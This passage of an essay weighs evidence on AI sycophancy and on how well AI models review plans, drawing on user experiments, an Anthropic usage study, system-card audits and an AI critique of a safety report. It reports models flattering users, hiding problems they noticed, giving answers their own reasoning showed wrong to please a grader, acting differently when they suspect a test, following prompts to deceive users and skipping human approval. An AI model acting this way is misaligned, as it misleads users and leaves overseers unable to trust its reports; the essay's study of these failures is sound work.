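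Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did include a neutral version in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*. They had 500 people discuss a personal situation with three unlabelled versions of GPT-4o, one affirming, one neutral and one challenging. After three turns with each, people chose the version they most wanted to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the affirming one, and the rest split fairly evenly between the other two.

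Participants who chose the affirming version were more likely to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version were more likely to say its advice was the most objective. Nearly half of the participants did not choose the affirming assistant, even though they were discussing personal troubles, where people have good reason to want comfort. Someone who wants a plan checked might choose differently, but the experiment did not include such a task.

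The same team also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Those given an assistant had 12 conversations with an affirming, neutral or challenging version. People with the affirming version found the conversations more helpful and were more inclined to act on the advice. They also ended up more certain of their views than people with the challenging version, but not significantly more certain than people with the neutral one. If the same is true of research plans, a review would need to raise an objection, not just leave out praise, to make a researcher seriously doubt her plan.

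*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* comes closer to reviewing because it includes feedback on people's own writing. In one experiment, 198 people each wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones. They then asked for feedback at least twice from an assistant with one of four personas. Another 200 people discussed policy questions with the same personas.

People rated the objective persona as less respectful and less satisfying than the default and both sycophantic personas. They also trusted it less than the default. Its feedback did not lead to detectably better emails, as graded by a model that was not told which persona had helped.

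Here the tougher assistant lost approval and produced no measurable benefit. But a complaint about headphones rarely has a fatal flaw, so the objective persona had little chance to help. In the monitor test, a tough review could help enormously, but only if it stopped her from relying on a bad monitor. A satisfaction survey at the end of the conversation would miss that benefit and record only that the reviewer had been unpleasant.

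### The commercial incentive to please

Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy. Users rate sycophantic responses highly and return to the models that give them, and training on those ratings then makes the models more sycophantic. The researchers doubt that the market will fix this by itself, and suggest that regulators could require tests for sycophancy before a model is released.

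Developers' incentive to make assistants flatter users is real but probably limited. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the two sycophantic personas earned no better ratings than the default assistant, so a developer may gain nothing by making an assistant flatter users more than current ones do. OpenAI also withdrew a model that its test users had liked. The ratings do, however, discourage developers from making assistants much tougher, since only the objective persona lost approval.

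People who use assistants at work give companies a reason to reduce sycophancy. As Carlsmith points out, sycophancy also hurts commercial work, and a programmer whose assistant approves broken code may switch to a competitor. Companies seem to be trying to reduce it. According to an Associated Press report carried by ScienceAlert, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI commented directly on Cheng's findings, but both pointed to their recent work on the problem.

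However, professional customers can only punish the failures they discover. They may complain about a reviewer that wastes their time with false alarms, but they won't complain that a review missed sabotage they don't know about.

### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

Experiments can show what people like, but not how often an assistant flatters them in ordinary use. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) is one of the few sources of such figures. Anthropic took a million conversations from March and April 2026 and narrowed them to about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their personal lives. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether Claude had been sycophantic.

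It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total but about a third of the sycophantic ones. A typical failure was agreeing that the user's partner was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, and in 9% of the others. Anthropic thinks pressure from the user is part of the cause, which would fit the experiments where models abandon right answers. But pushback was also more common in conversations about relationships, where the rate of sycophancy was high anyway. Conversations with pushback are probably longer too, which would give the model more chances to say something sycophantic.

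Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training its next models. Claude wrote two responses to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's constitution. In later tests, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic says it can't tell how much of the improvement came from this training, because many things changed between the two models.

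The tests used real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had behaved sycophantically. Each new model had to continue the conversation as if it had written the earlier replies, which made the test hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. But choosing conversations that older models had handled badly may have made the newer models look better by comparison.

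The 9% figure covers only personal guidance, so it doesn't measure how often Claude reviews a technical plan too favourably. The study left out requests for objective information, which would have excluded a request to review the monitor test. The grader also checked for behaviour visible in the conversation, such as whether Claude pushed back, held its position under challenge and kept its praise in proportion. A polite, balanced review that suggested error bars but never mentioned hidden sabotage would probably have passed.

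### System cards and simulated users

Developers also publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 includes an automated audit in which one model, the investigator, plays the user and tries to provoke bad behaviour from the model under test. The investigator works from about 1,450 written scenarios and can invent documents, simulate tool results, or rewind a conversation and try something else. Another model, Mythos Preview, reads the transcripts and scores each one on several dozen traits. Anthropic ran about 2,900 of these investigations per model.

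The audit defines sycophancy as unprompted excessive praise or validation of bad ideas. Sonnet 5 gave more "wet blanket" answers, which Anthropic says is "potentially linked" to its improvement on sycophancy. Fein and colleagues found a similar trade-off in reward models. Sonnet 5 also left out important facts less often than Sonnet 4.6.

People who tried Sonnet 5 before its release gave similar feedback. Anthropic staff described a cooler tone in personal conversations and less sycophancy. They also complained of preachiness and excessive hedging on factual questions. These are anecdotes, and Anthropic notes that some don't match its measurements.

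The audit can test many more situations than people could, but it counts a reply as validating a bad idea only if the judge detects that the idea is bad. That is easy when someone plans to quit a job with no savings, and much harder when an experiment is missing a condition. The investigator, the judge and the model under test were all Anthropic's own, so they may miss the same flaws. Anthropic also cautions that the audit's scores are mainly useful for comparing models, because the absolute values depend on the mix of scenarios.

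A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test. Sonnet 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in about 6% of the audit's transcripts, and its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic has so far found only modest effects on its behaviour, but a larger effect would make the audit a poor guide to how the model behaves in ordinary reviews.

Some of the card's most relevant evidence for critique comes from a review of tens of thousands of transcripts from the model's training. Anthropic found cases where Sonnet 5 thought a problem contained a typo and solved a corrected version without telling the user. In others, its assumptions about the grader led it to give an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong. It once answered 300 after careful reasoning had led to a huge number, because it guessed that the problem's author wanted a small, neat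 one.

In these cases, the model noticed a problem and did not report it. The last example also resembles the grader-seeking that Højmark and colleagues measured in o3. Anthropic gives no rate for this behaviour, and it occurred in training, where a grader really was scoring the answers. But it shows that a model can hide a problem for reasons other than sparing someone's feelings.

A model that flatters users less is not necessarily more honest overall. Sonnet 5 was slightly more willing than Sonnet 4.6 to follow system prompts that told it to deceive users, although it still did so rarely. According to Anthropic, a later model, Mythos 5.1, is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. In some circumstances, it more often follows system prompts that tell it to state something it knows is false. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on their system card, explains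 that the public model Fable 5.1 is the same model with added safety filters.

The person who asks for a review often didn't write the system prompt. A company could instruct its reviewing tool to keep customers' morale high, or to describe the company's own product as secure. The model might resist pressure from a researcher using the tool and still give her a misleading review because it was following the company's instructions.

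### An AI review of a safety assessment

Before publishing the Sonnet 5 card, Anthropic asked a copy of Mythos Preview to critique the nearly finished section on alignment. It asked whether the draft contained any material misrepresentations or left out important concerns. The reviewer could read many of the company's internal discussions and send other copies to examine particular questions.

The reviewer concluded that the draft was a fair summary with no material misrepresentations, but noted that it did not fully describe a pattern in which Sonnet 5 took shortcuts around human approval and that it understated the range of areas in which the model had become worse. One passage was gentler than the internal version, which the reviewer considered normal discretion for an author. The reviewer also pointed out a missing caveat that would have made Sonnet 5 look better.

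The reviewer therefore named faults and approved the card anyway. That may well have been right, since none of the faults was obviously fatal. The review may also have improved the card, because the published version discusses the shortcuts around human approval. But only someone who had read the internal discussions could tell whether the faults were as minor as the review suggested.

The published review was also a revision of an earlier version, which had raised two other concerns. The reviewer had written that the section did not mention that Sonnet 5 had become worse on two guidelines for responding to suicidal users, a subject Anthropic normally leaves out of that section, and that it said too little about leaks of confidential information. It dropped both concerns after a short conversation with a person about what the section was meant to cover, and after looking further into the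 leaks and concluding that they had not become more common overall. These sound like good reasons, but a reviewer that was merely giving way could have made the same revision.

Anthropic also discovered that the reviewer tended to find its reviews of earlier system cards and write something very similar unless it was told to avoid them. This resembles the complacency in other experiments.

The main limit of the exercise is that Anthropic asked the reviewer to compare the draft with what people at the company already believed, not to look for flaws that nobody had noticed. That comparison is a good way to catch a report that hides bad news. But if the whole company had overlooked that its monitor tests never included hidden sabotage, the draft would still have matched the internal discussions, and the reviewer could have truthfully called it a fair summary.

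A developer could test such reviews by removing an important finding from some drafts, or by adding a flawed experiment that no internal discussion mentions. It could then count how often the reviewer reports the problem, and how often it reports similar problems in unaltered drafts.
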